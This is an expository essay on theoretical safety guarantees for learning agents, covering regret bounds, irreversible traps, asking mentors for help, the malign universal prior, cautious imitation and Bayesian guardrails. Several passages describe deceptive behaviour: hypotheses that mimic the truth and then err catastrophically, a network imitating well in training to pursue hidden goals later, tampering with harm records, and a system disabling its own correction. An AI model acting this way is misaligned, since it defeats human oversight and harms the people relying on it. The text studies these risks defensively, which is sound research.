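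A system may do badly when its inputs change, but developers can keep retraining it on the new inputs. If they could measure the loss from every decision exactly, and the loss function were convex, the standard training method of gradient descent would satisfy a regret bound. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano argues informally that they should still satisfy a similar bound relative to the best model that training can easily find, and that the main remaining problem is to find a good objective.

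The bound is useful only if $\rho k$ is small. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system each make 1,000 decisions a day, and developers retrain it weekly. Then $k$ is 70 million, and even if no decision can cost more than a dollar, the copies could lose $70 million before the first correction. Christiano also warns that low-stakes settings can be dangerous. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in thousands of small steps, an AI system could still cause great harm through steps that people couldn't understand. Retraining would not help, because nobody would recognize the steps as errors.

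In a high-stakes setting, one error can be catastrophic, for example if the system disables the process that would have corrected it. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* notes that it is hard to say much about when a learner's errors occur, so they may come at the worst time. The essay *online guarantees and ai control* likewise concludes that a traditional online guarantee is probably not enough for most uses in AI control. For these settings, Christiano hopes to combine good average performance with a separate guarantee that the system never fails catastrophically. He thinks this might be feasible because a system can leave a wide safety margin around anything irreversible.

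In an online discussion, a critic objected that these two guarantees miss cases where many minor errors are correlated. Suppose eleven copies of a system vote on a decision and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes, but it is wrong 1% of the time if the errors all come from the same flaw in the model. The harm an error does can also depend on other decisions. For example, one wrong character can break a computer program, and a second then does no further damage.

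Christiano conceded that no one can separate the risk of catastrophe from the rest of a task. He replied that the system's overseer can account for such interactions when scoring each decision, for instance by penalizing the first wrong character heavily. His formal bound allows for correlated errors, since the factor $k$ covers the case in which every decision before retraining is wrong. But $\rho$ must then be large enough to cover the decision that completes a harmful pattern, so the stakes may no longer be low.

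Another participant pointed out that a system which has so far made 1,000 fewer errors than its bound allows could get its next 1,000 decisions wrong. Christiano agreed, but he wants to use average performance to test a model for catastrophic behaviour. If each decision is a test of the same model, at least one of the next 1,001 must succeed, provided that some learnable tester would succeed every time. A failed test does no harm in itself, so developers can keep repeating it, which they can't do with an irreversible action.

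## What can be guaranteed when an error cannot be undone?

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 unit of reward per step forever, and the other leads to a room where it earns nothing. Neither room has a way out. In one possible world the left door leads to the bad room, and in the other the right door does. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it has gone through a door.

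If the agent goes left with probability $p$, it ends up in the bad room with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so the agent's expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $T/2$ in one of the worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to introduce traps, which are states that, once entered, make regret grow in proportion to the number of steps.

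A pointwise guarantee is no easier to get here than a uniform one, because with only two worlds, the larger of the two pointwise bounds would also be a uniform bound. An eventual guarantee of small average regret fails too, because the average stays at 1/2 or more however long the agent runs. The example is trivial as a prediction problem, since the agent needs at most one mistake to find out which world it is in, but after that mistake it can't leave the bad room.

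Most theorems about reinforcement learning assume that errors can be undone. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and others that the environment resets after each episode. A developer can check the second assumption if she resets the environment herself, as in a simulator, but she can't restore a patient to his condition before surgery. Kosoy notes that an algorithm with sublinear regret under these assumptions eventually enters every trap it encounters, if it works for a general enough class of environments.

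### Optimal from here on

Another way round the problem is to compare the agent at each step with the best policy from the position it has already reached, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) do in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let $V^*_t$ be that policy's discounted future reward from step $t$, and $V_t$ the agent's. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if $V^*_t - V_t$ tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero, which allows infinitely many bad errors as long as they become rare. Neither definition includes a rate or a deadline for convergence.

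By this standard, an agent in the bad room performs perfectly, because no policy could earn more there. Lattimore and Hutter point this out themselves and think it is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

AIXI, the agent based on Solomonoff's mixture, fails to meet even this standard. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its predictions about the results of the actions it takes converge to the truth, but it may never learn what other actions would have done. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this and extended the result to any fixed prior. The key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

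*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this can happen with a simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 that it will never give any reward. The agent discounts future reward by 10% per step. At the start, testing the second action once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give any reward, and no later test is worth the lost reward. If the action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could have got from then on.

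A Bayesian agent's prior affects how much it explores, and a bad prior can have a permanent effect. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. This prior mixes an ordinary universal prior with a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If this world has 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation will lead to permanent zero reward. It then keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from it.

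This prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the prediction bounds from dominance still hold. Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of errors to Solomonoff's predictor, but it can change everything AIXI does. The agent cannot discover that its prior is bad, because both parts of the mixture predict the same observations as long as it obeys. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not distinguish it from any other policy.

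### Exploring until something breaks

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, but Lattimore and Hutter show that it is hard to explore by the right amount. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. If the agent is deterministic, we can define a second world in which choosing "down" for long enough after that point makes it give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it never discovers the higher reward. Therefore, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least if its discounting is computable. Weakly asymptotically optimal agents exist for some kinds of discounting, but deterministic ones are not computable.

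Randomness helps because it lets an agent explore less and less often without ever stopping. If the agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 7 more times by the billionth. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called Inq, whose chance of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided that it doesn't become more farsighted over time.

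A year later, Cohen and colleagues showed that this kind of success is dangerous. Their theorem in the paper on curiosity applies to any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. For such an agent, any given event, including its own destruction, will with probability one either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause the event with more than some fixed probability. They call an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction "incapacitated", noting that mental hospitals treat even pens as a means of self-harm.

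To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent has pressed a red button $n$ times and then never presses it again. In another computable world, everything has been the same so far, but one more press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent must do nearly as well as possible in that world too, so it has to press again. This reasoning applies to every $n$, and to every computable plan of fixed length in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up. If each press has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving ten million presses is below 0.005%.

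The proof assumes that the agent isn't already getting close to the maximum reward forever in the true world, since it would then have no reason to press again. Cohen and colleagues say that the result applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. The result depends mainly on the requirement to do well in every computable world, however far-fetched. A designer can check whether she has imposed that requirement and can drop it.

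The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give a time by which the destruction will happen. An agent that pressed the button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would need about $e^{10{,}000{,}000}$ steps to reach ten million presses. An agent's danger in its first year depends on how much it explores early on, which the theorem doesn't measure.

AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. A reader of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about their paper, asked why designers shouldn't then aim for Bayesian optimality instead. The reply was that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so Bayesian optimality doesn't ensure a good balance between learning and staying safe.

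Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever defers to her, but again the guarantee doesn't specify how long this takes. Mentee's exploration is also only as safe as the mentor. A human mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated for her to think of, and she might not recognize the danger if someone else proposed them.

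### Cosmic rays and safety before the limit

Cohen had earlier proved that a certain agent was "benign" in the limit, and *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* asks whether designers could aim for anything stronger. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince an agent that correctly learns human values from evidence that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so they have a tiny but positive probability of writing exactly this sequence into the agent's memory. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than one. The argument fails in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner should be able to handle.

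Cohen added that he would accept the risk from cosmic rays. A commenter objected to the title because the post showed only that nobody yet had a concrete result stronger than asymptotic safety. Given Cohen's generous assumption about learning values, the commenter expected a PAC-type bound to be possible, under which the agent would probably be close to optimal by some time $T$. The commenter doubted that such results exist for general environments but thought they probably do for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

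As the objection says, cosmic rays rule out a guarantee with probability exactly one, though not a lifetime guarantee that fails once in $10^{20}$ cases. But a bound that applies only from time $T$ doesn't protect the agent before then, and in the two-door example the agent makes its fatal choice at step 1.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically". Her regret bound counts losses from the first step, including everything the agent loses by falling into a trap.

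### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's setting, the agent can act itself or delegate the step to an advisor, who then acts in its place while it watches. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both a Markov decision process and how the advisor behaves in it. The theorem assumes that one of them is true and that, under each hypothesis, the advisor meets two conditions:

1. She never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
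2. In every state, she takes an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, as long as the true hypothesis is among them. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps it rule out hypotheses. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

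In the two-door example, the agent needs to delegate only once. The advisor goes right in the first world and left in the second, so her choice puts the agent in the good room and reveals which world it is in.

The agent discounts reward by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives it a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Regret here is the share of the maximum possible reward that the agent loses over this horizon. Kosoy proves that under each of the $N$ hypotheses, it is at most

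$$C\left(N^6 \,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon + A\Big)(\tau+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\tau$ measures how costly recoverable errors can be, and $C$ is a constant. As a function of $N$ alone, the bound grows like $N^{3/2}(\ln N)^{1/4}$. Take $C$ and $\tau$ to be 1, with ten hypotheses, ten actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound then falls below 0.1 only when the horizon reaches about a trillion steps. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the required horizon more than 64 times as long. Delegations grow much more slowly, since a horizon 10,000 times as long requires only about ten times as many.

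This is a uniform bound over the $N$ hypotheses, and it limits the risk of a trap without removing it. If a trap near the start would lose the agent half of all possible reward, a regret bound of 0.1 keeps the chance of falling into it to at most 20%. The agent can still fall into a trap if it discards the true hypothesis by mistake. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, and a longer horizon makes the agent more cautious. Kosoy says a version for infinitely many hypotheses is possible, but its guarantee would be pointwise.

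A reader suggested that the agent was safe only because it limited itself to actions the human had already taken in the same state. Kosoy answered that the agent generalizes through its hypotheses. If it needed to see the same state again, its regret would grow with the number of states, but the regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses instead. She also suggested that the approach could extend beyond finite Markov decision processes if the advisor never strays so far that getting back to the best course takes too long. The reader objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no very important irreversible effects, so the assumption can hold approximately.

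The guarantee depends mostly on the first condition for the advisor, which nobody can fully check. The advisor's record has the same limits as a clean test record, since even 10,000 independent decisions without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000. Some disasters also take years to become visible. Kosoy has a version that allows the advisor a small chance of causing irreversible harm. Kosoy wants this partly because an aligned AI system might have to stop a dangerous one, which a human advisor could not do alone. The second condition is easier to test where experts can identify the best action afterwards.

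In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes her method as starting with strong assumptions and then weakening them. An earlier protocol assumed that the user takes the best action more often than any other. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes only that the user sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap, and a later protocol, HTDL, assumes even less.

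### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A real agent may never see the same situation twice, and may have no finite list of hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let it transfer advice between similar situations instead. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y)$ be the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these chances. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

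$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m_t) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the mentor's action and $y_t$ the agent's.

A small average risk isn't enough when an error cannot be undone. An agent with a 0.1% risk of such an error per round has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds, and less than a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for 10,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total expected regret to tend to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. The designer sets the agent's parameters for a particular horizon, so this means that an agent set up for a longer horizon has a smaller total excess risk over its whole run, not that the risk disappears during a run.

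The similarity assumption is that if two situations are a distance $r$ apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$. This isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and split this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe. The wrong action carries a small risk that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section, which satisfies the assumption with $L = 1$.

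An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, which carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks questions tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, the largest possible value.

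The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class. This class must either have finite Littlestone dimension, or have finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated in any one region. The agent learns to predict the mentor with a version of the weighted-experts method, which it updates only when it asks the mentor a question. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already answered a question about a similar situation with the action the agent is about to take.

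The prediction method bounds the number of errors the agent makes, and asking questions about unfamiliar situations bounds the harm from each error. The product of these two bounds tends to zero as the horizon grows.

Both total regret and the number of questions depend on how many numbers, $n$, are needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over $T$ rounds total regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million rounds, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions when $n = 1$, but a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions when $n = 10$.

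These guarantees only compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe herself, low regret doesn't make the agent safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may then be better to avoid the application altogether. The constant $L$ also makes the bound hard to use. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but nobody can calculate how safe the agent is without it. Estimating $L$ would require knowing the probabilities of catastrophe, and in practice people observe only whether one occurred. The similarity assumption can't simply be dropped, because if every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no errors at all. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for classes with finite VC dimension and well-spread situations.

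### Earning reward without a way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not do anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, possible traps, no resets and ordinary rewards. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and run separately for $T$ steps, and their expected total rewards are then compared. If the mentor chooses the good room at the two doors and the agent chooses the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly $T$, a loss that asymptotic optimality would not count.

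The proof converts a standard learner into a safe one in three stages. Suppose the horizon is 100 million steps, one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, $L$ is 1, and the mentor's policy comes from a class with Littlestone dimension 1.

1. A learner that saw the mentor's action at every step would make at most one mistake in predicting it. The agent asks at random in only 1% of steps and learns from those, which raises the limit on its expected mistakes to 100.
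2. The agent also asks whenever no earlier question within a distance of 1/10,000 led to the action it is about to take. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 1/10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of at most 1%.
3. The agent never observes the risks, so this limit holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. One such definition is ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. If the total chance of this is at most 1%, the expected loss at each step is at most about 0.01 units.

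The third stage keeps the same algorithm and uses the guarantee about catastrophe to bound regret, which is at most $T+1$ times the total excess risk. This bound requires that similar situations also lead to similar next states under the mentor's actions.

In general, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bringing both down to 1% takes about $10^{4(n+1)}$ steps, which is 100 million for $n=1$, a trillion for $n=2$ and $10^{44}$ for $n=10$. Questions are the agent's only source of information, so it must ask enough of them to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could considerably reduce how many it needs.

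Kosoy's agent can approach optimal performance even if its advisor rarely makes the best choice. The mentored agent is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance, but it doesn't need a finite list of states or hypotheses.

The agent must also measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones, and this distance has to reflect danger. For example, if the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, the measure would have to place a 3.1 mm spot far from a 3 mm one. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. A developer can test a detector on examples she has collected, but the theorem requires it to be right in every situation the agent will meet.

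## Can a learner be protected from a hypothesis that errs at the worst moment?

The agents in the previous section ask a mentor for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. But a learner can also go wrong in a familiar situation if it trusts a hypothesis that has always been right before. An error budget, like the one for Solomonoff's predictor, limits how many errors such hypotheses can cause before they lose their weight, but not which predictions the errors fall on.

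### One error in 10,001 steps

Suppose a learner predicts whether a careful engineer would approve each command on a company's computers, and the system runs a command if the learner predicts approval. The learner considers only two hypotheses, a true one with prior weight 0.2 and a deceptive one with prior weight 0.8. They make the same predictions for the first 10,000 commands. Command 10,001 would delete all the company's backups. The true hypothesis predicts that the engineer would refuse it, but the deceptive one predicts that she would approve it.

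Both hypotheses predicted the first 10,000 answers correctly, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.2 and 0.8. The learner therefore assigns an 80% probability to approval, and the system deletes the backups. The engineer's reaction then refutes the deceptive hypothesis, but the backups are already gone.

The learner makes one error, which is within the bound of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ errors for a true hypothesis with weight 0.2. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the weights would be the same even after ten billion commands on which the hypotheses agree. If the weights were reversed, the learner would consider the right answer more likely, but if it chose its actions at random in proportion to its predictions, it would still approve the deletion with probability 20%.

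### Could the universal prior contain such hypotheses?

An error could fall on command 10,001 by bad luck. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, the set of weights behind Solomonoff's predictor, might also contain hypotheses whose errors fall where they do the most harm. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve and come to control much of it.
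2. To make predictions, a program also needs an output channel, a rule for reading bits off the simulated universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a single cell in the Game of Life, a simple grid world, sampled at a fixed frequency. The beings could guess which channels are likely and control what appears there.
3. They would have a reason to do so if people in other worlds used the universal prior for important decisions.
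4. The beings could pick such a decision-maker at random and broadcast the observations she has been receiving. When a broadcast matches the real data, the program keeps its weight.
5. At an important moment they could broadcast something false that serves their own aims.

For this to matter, the program must have a large weight compared with an honest one, which describes our physics and then locates the camera or other sensor that produces the data. Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits for the physics and 400 for the location, 700 in all. Suppose the beings' program needs 150 bits for their universe, 30 for the channel and their decision to use it, and 480 for their random choice of this particular sensor from all the important ones. At 660 bits, it has about a trillion times the honest program's weight. If the random choice took 530 bits instead, the honest program would have about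 1,000 times the weight of the other. I.e. the conclusion turns on a few dozen bits, in lengths that nobody knows how to calculate. (All these figures are invented.)

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the honest hypothesis takes fewer bits to describe. The beings have to locate the sensor too, so that requirement gives them no advantage. If considering only important and exploitable worlds saves bits, a program could sample from those worlds directly, without simulating any beings, and there would then be no reason to expect well-timed errors. Defenders of Christiano's argument reply that defining "important" directly may take more bits than describing a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out themselves.

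In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Cohen had also objected that the beings can't know what effect their actions have, because they can't observe their program's output and, for every program that writes a 1 in a given state, an equally simple one writes a 0. Christiano answered that they could try many possible channels with few resources, without ever getting feedback. Only a tiny fraction of output rules would respond to them, but only a tiny fraction would read off our camera either.

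*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program can't compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is slow. A commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can often guess how the government will decide whom to trust without simulating it.

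Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings' program really were the simpler explanation, we should believe it about our own lives. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reports that its author once held a similar view but now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Anyone who reasons about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff's predictor doesn't assume this about itself. The fact that its data come from a sensor on a robot and not from, say, the inside of a star may therefore need explaining, and a hypothesis about beings who target decision-makers would explain it. The post adds that, for the argument to work, the beings' universe must be simple and produce life early, and the beings must care about other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals in other programs. Its author guesses that the universal prior isn't malign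 in practice.

Error bounds can't establish whether a learner is protected from such a hypothesis. In the comments on that post, one reader cited the bounds as a reason to trust a version of the predictor with limits on program length and running time. Another offered about $400 for an explanation of why the bounds would rule out hypotheses with goals of their own. This reader's objection was that such hypotheses can predict very well on average and choose when to err. The backup example supports the second reader.

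Cohen and Hutter's paper is mainly about imitation learners, AI systems that learn to predict what a human would do and then do it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that much power would accept human extinction. Taking control and letting humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, which an advanced imitation learner should not produce. One critic objected that we have no data on what people would do with that much power, but also thinks imitation learning is probably safe.

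A system could be an excellent imitator by any average measure and still fail once, so this argument needs a reason to think that no heavily weighted hypothesis errs only at the worst moment. The rest of the paper tries to supply one by rebutting six arguments, including Christiano's. Another of the six concerns a neural network that imitates well in training only so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that a network can predict humans without having beliefs about its own future. They also expect training to remove the part of the network that has the goal, because during training that part only approves the output of the part that imitates. They admit that this last argument isn't conclusive.

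### Answering "I don't know"

A learner can avoid the error at command 10,001 by noticing that its hypotheses disagree and asking the engineer, even if it doesn't know which hypothesis is deceptive.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a model of learning called KWIK. For every input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the right answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must make no errors in the whole run. The number of times it says "I don't know" must be bounded, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The model assumes that the true hypothesis is in the learner's hypothesis class.

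For a finite class $H$ without noise, the learner can keep the same list of hypotheses as the halving algorithm, but answer only when they all agree and otherwise ask for the correct answer. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most $|H|-1$ questions. In the backups example, it asks once, at the point where a wrong hypothesis would have erred.

In one of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacekeeper, so the owner needs at most 379 questions, even though more than a million groups could turn up.

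Other classes can require far more questions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider the rules that answer 1 on exactly one string of 20 bits. As we saw, one mistake is enough to learn this class, but a KWIK learner may have to ask 1,048,575 questions, because any new string could be the one where the answer is 1.

A learner that may make up to $k$ mistakes needs at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ questions. For any class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses, this is at most 2,048 questions if one mistake is allowed and 80 if four are. The learner saves questions by following the majority whenever only a few hypotheses disagree. But the correct hypothesis may be among those few, and an adversary can choose when that happens, so even a single allowed mistake could be deleting the backups.

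### An imitator that asks

The KWIK method doesn't work directly for infinite classes, because some hypothesis may disagree at every step. It also doesn't work directly for people who don't always act the same way, because a single observation may not rule out any hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, handle both problems by ignoring hypotheses that have become too implausible. Their imitator learns from a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. Each hypothesis is a possible policy for the demonstrator and assigns a probability to each action.

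At every step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by their current weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number the designer chooses. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act. For example, if one kept hypothesis gives "approve" 90% and "refuse" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator approves with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If $\alpha$ is at most 0.2, both lowest probabilities are zero on the command to delete the backups, so the imitator is certain to ask.

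The imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true hypothesis is among those the imitator keeps. This holds at every step, no matter when a false hypothesis errs.

The true hypothesis loses weight when the demonstrator happens to act atypically. But the inverse of its weight never rises on average, so the chance that this inverse ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%. In general, if the true hypothesis has prior weight $w$, the probability that the imitator keeps it at every step is at least $1-\alpha/w$, which is 99% when $\alpha = w/100$.

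The number of questions is harder to control. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, and let $A$ be the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \theta_t^3\right] \ \le\ \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, though the imitator may never stop asking. With two actions, $w = 1/1000$ and $\alpha = w/100$, the right-hand side is about $5\times10^{19}$, so an imitator could ask at every one of the first $5\times10^{19}$ steps without violating the bound. Halving $w$, and $\alpha$ with it, makes the bound about 16 times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

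In their toy example, the imitator does much better than the bound guarantees. A travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. With about half a million hypotheses and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$ if the hypotheses start with equal weights. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions, about 4% of the expected number of restaurant requests, and no client left.

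Initial training can help by raising the weight of the truth before the imitator acts alone, but only if the false hypotheses predict differently from the truth during that training. Cohen and colleagues mention that the weight of the truth rises very slowly if each false hypothesis disagrees with the truth at a different step. Deceptive hypotheses that match the truth until a critical step fit this case.

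Another theorem shows that if the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to cause some event over a whole run, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. However, the bound on the imitator's probability shrinks extremely slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. With the figures above and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $10^{-158{,}000{,}000}$, so in practice the theorem protects only against events that she would never cause.

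The lowest probability matters here because an average can be unsafe. A common safeguard in reinforcement learning penalizes an agent for straying from a predictor of trusted behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent if the predictor is Bayesian. They propose replacing the principle in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

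### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if it is too likely to cause harm. The hypotheses are theories of the world, and each gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Because the true theory is unknown, the guardrail searches for one that is both cautious and plausible.

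If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of current weight and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations $N$, the true probability of harm is never higher than this theory predicts. They don't say how large $N$ is, so this is an eventual guarantee.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For that case they use the same rule as the imitator to decide which theories to keep, and take the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true theory, this figure is at least as high as the true probability for every action at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$. There is no waiting time. (A simpler bound uses all the theories and divides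 by $\delta w$. With $w = 1/1000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a theory with a weight of 1% and a predicted risk of 1% already makes that bound 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability.)

This also helps with a problem about how people record harm. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts recorded harm. They agree as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data can't separate them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

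The bound covers one action at a time. If a guardrail allows actions with a 10% risk of disaster, an agent that takes 25 of them has a 93% chance of causing at least one disaster.

A deceptive theory can also do damage by predicting harm from a harmless action. If the guardrail keeps that theory, it blocks the action, and the agent never gets the evidence that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this excess caution, but suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

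### If the learner drops the truth

The imitator and the guardrail both depend on keeping the true hypothesis, so $\alpha$ must be well below that hypothesis's prior weight. Designers usually don't know this weight, because they don't know which hypothesis is true. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating it.

Suppose a designer thinks that $w$ is about one in a thousand and sets $\alpha$ to one in 100,000, but $w$ is really one in a million. Then $\alpha/w$ is 10, and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the earlier example, where the beings' program had a trillion times the honest program's weight, this $\alpha$ would exclude the honest program from the start. The imitator asks only when the hypotheses it has kept disagree. If the beings' program were the only one left, the imitator would follow it at the crucial step without asking anyone, and the designer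 would get no warning.

A much smaller $\alpha$ is safer, but cutting it by a factor of ten multiplies the bound on the number of questions by 1,000. The learner may also have to compare up to $1/\alpha$ hypotheses at every step, since the hypothesis ranked $n$-th can't have more than $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$.

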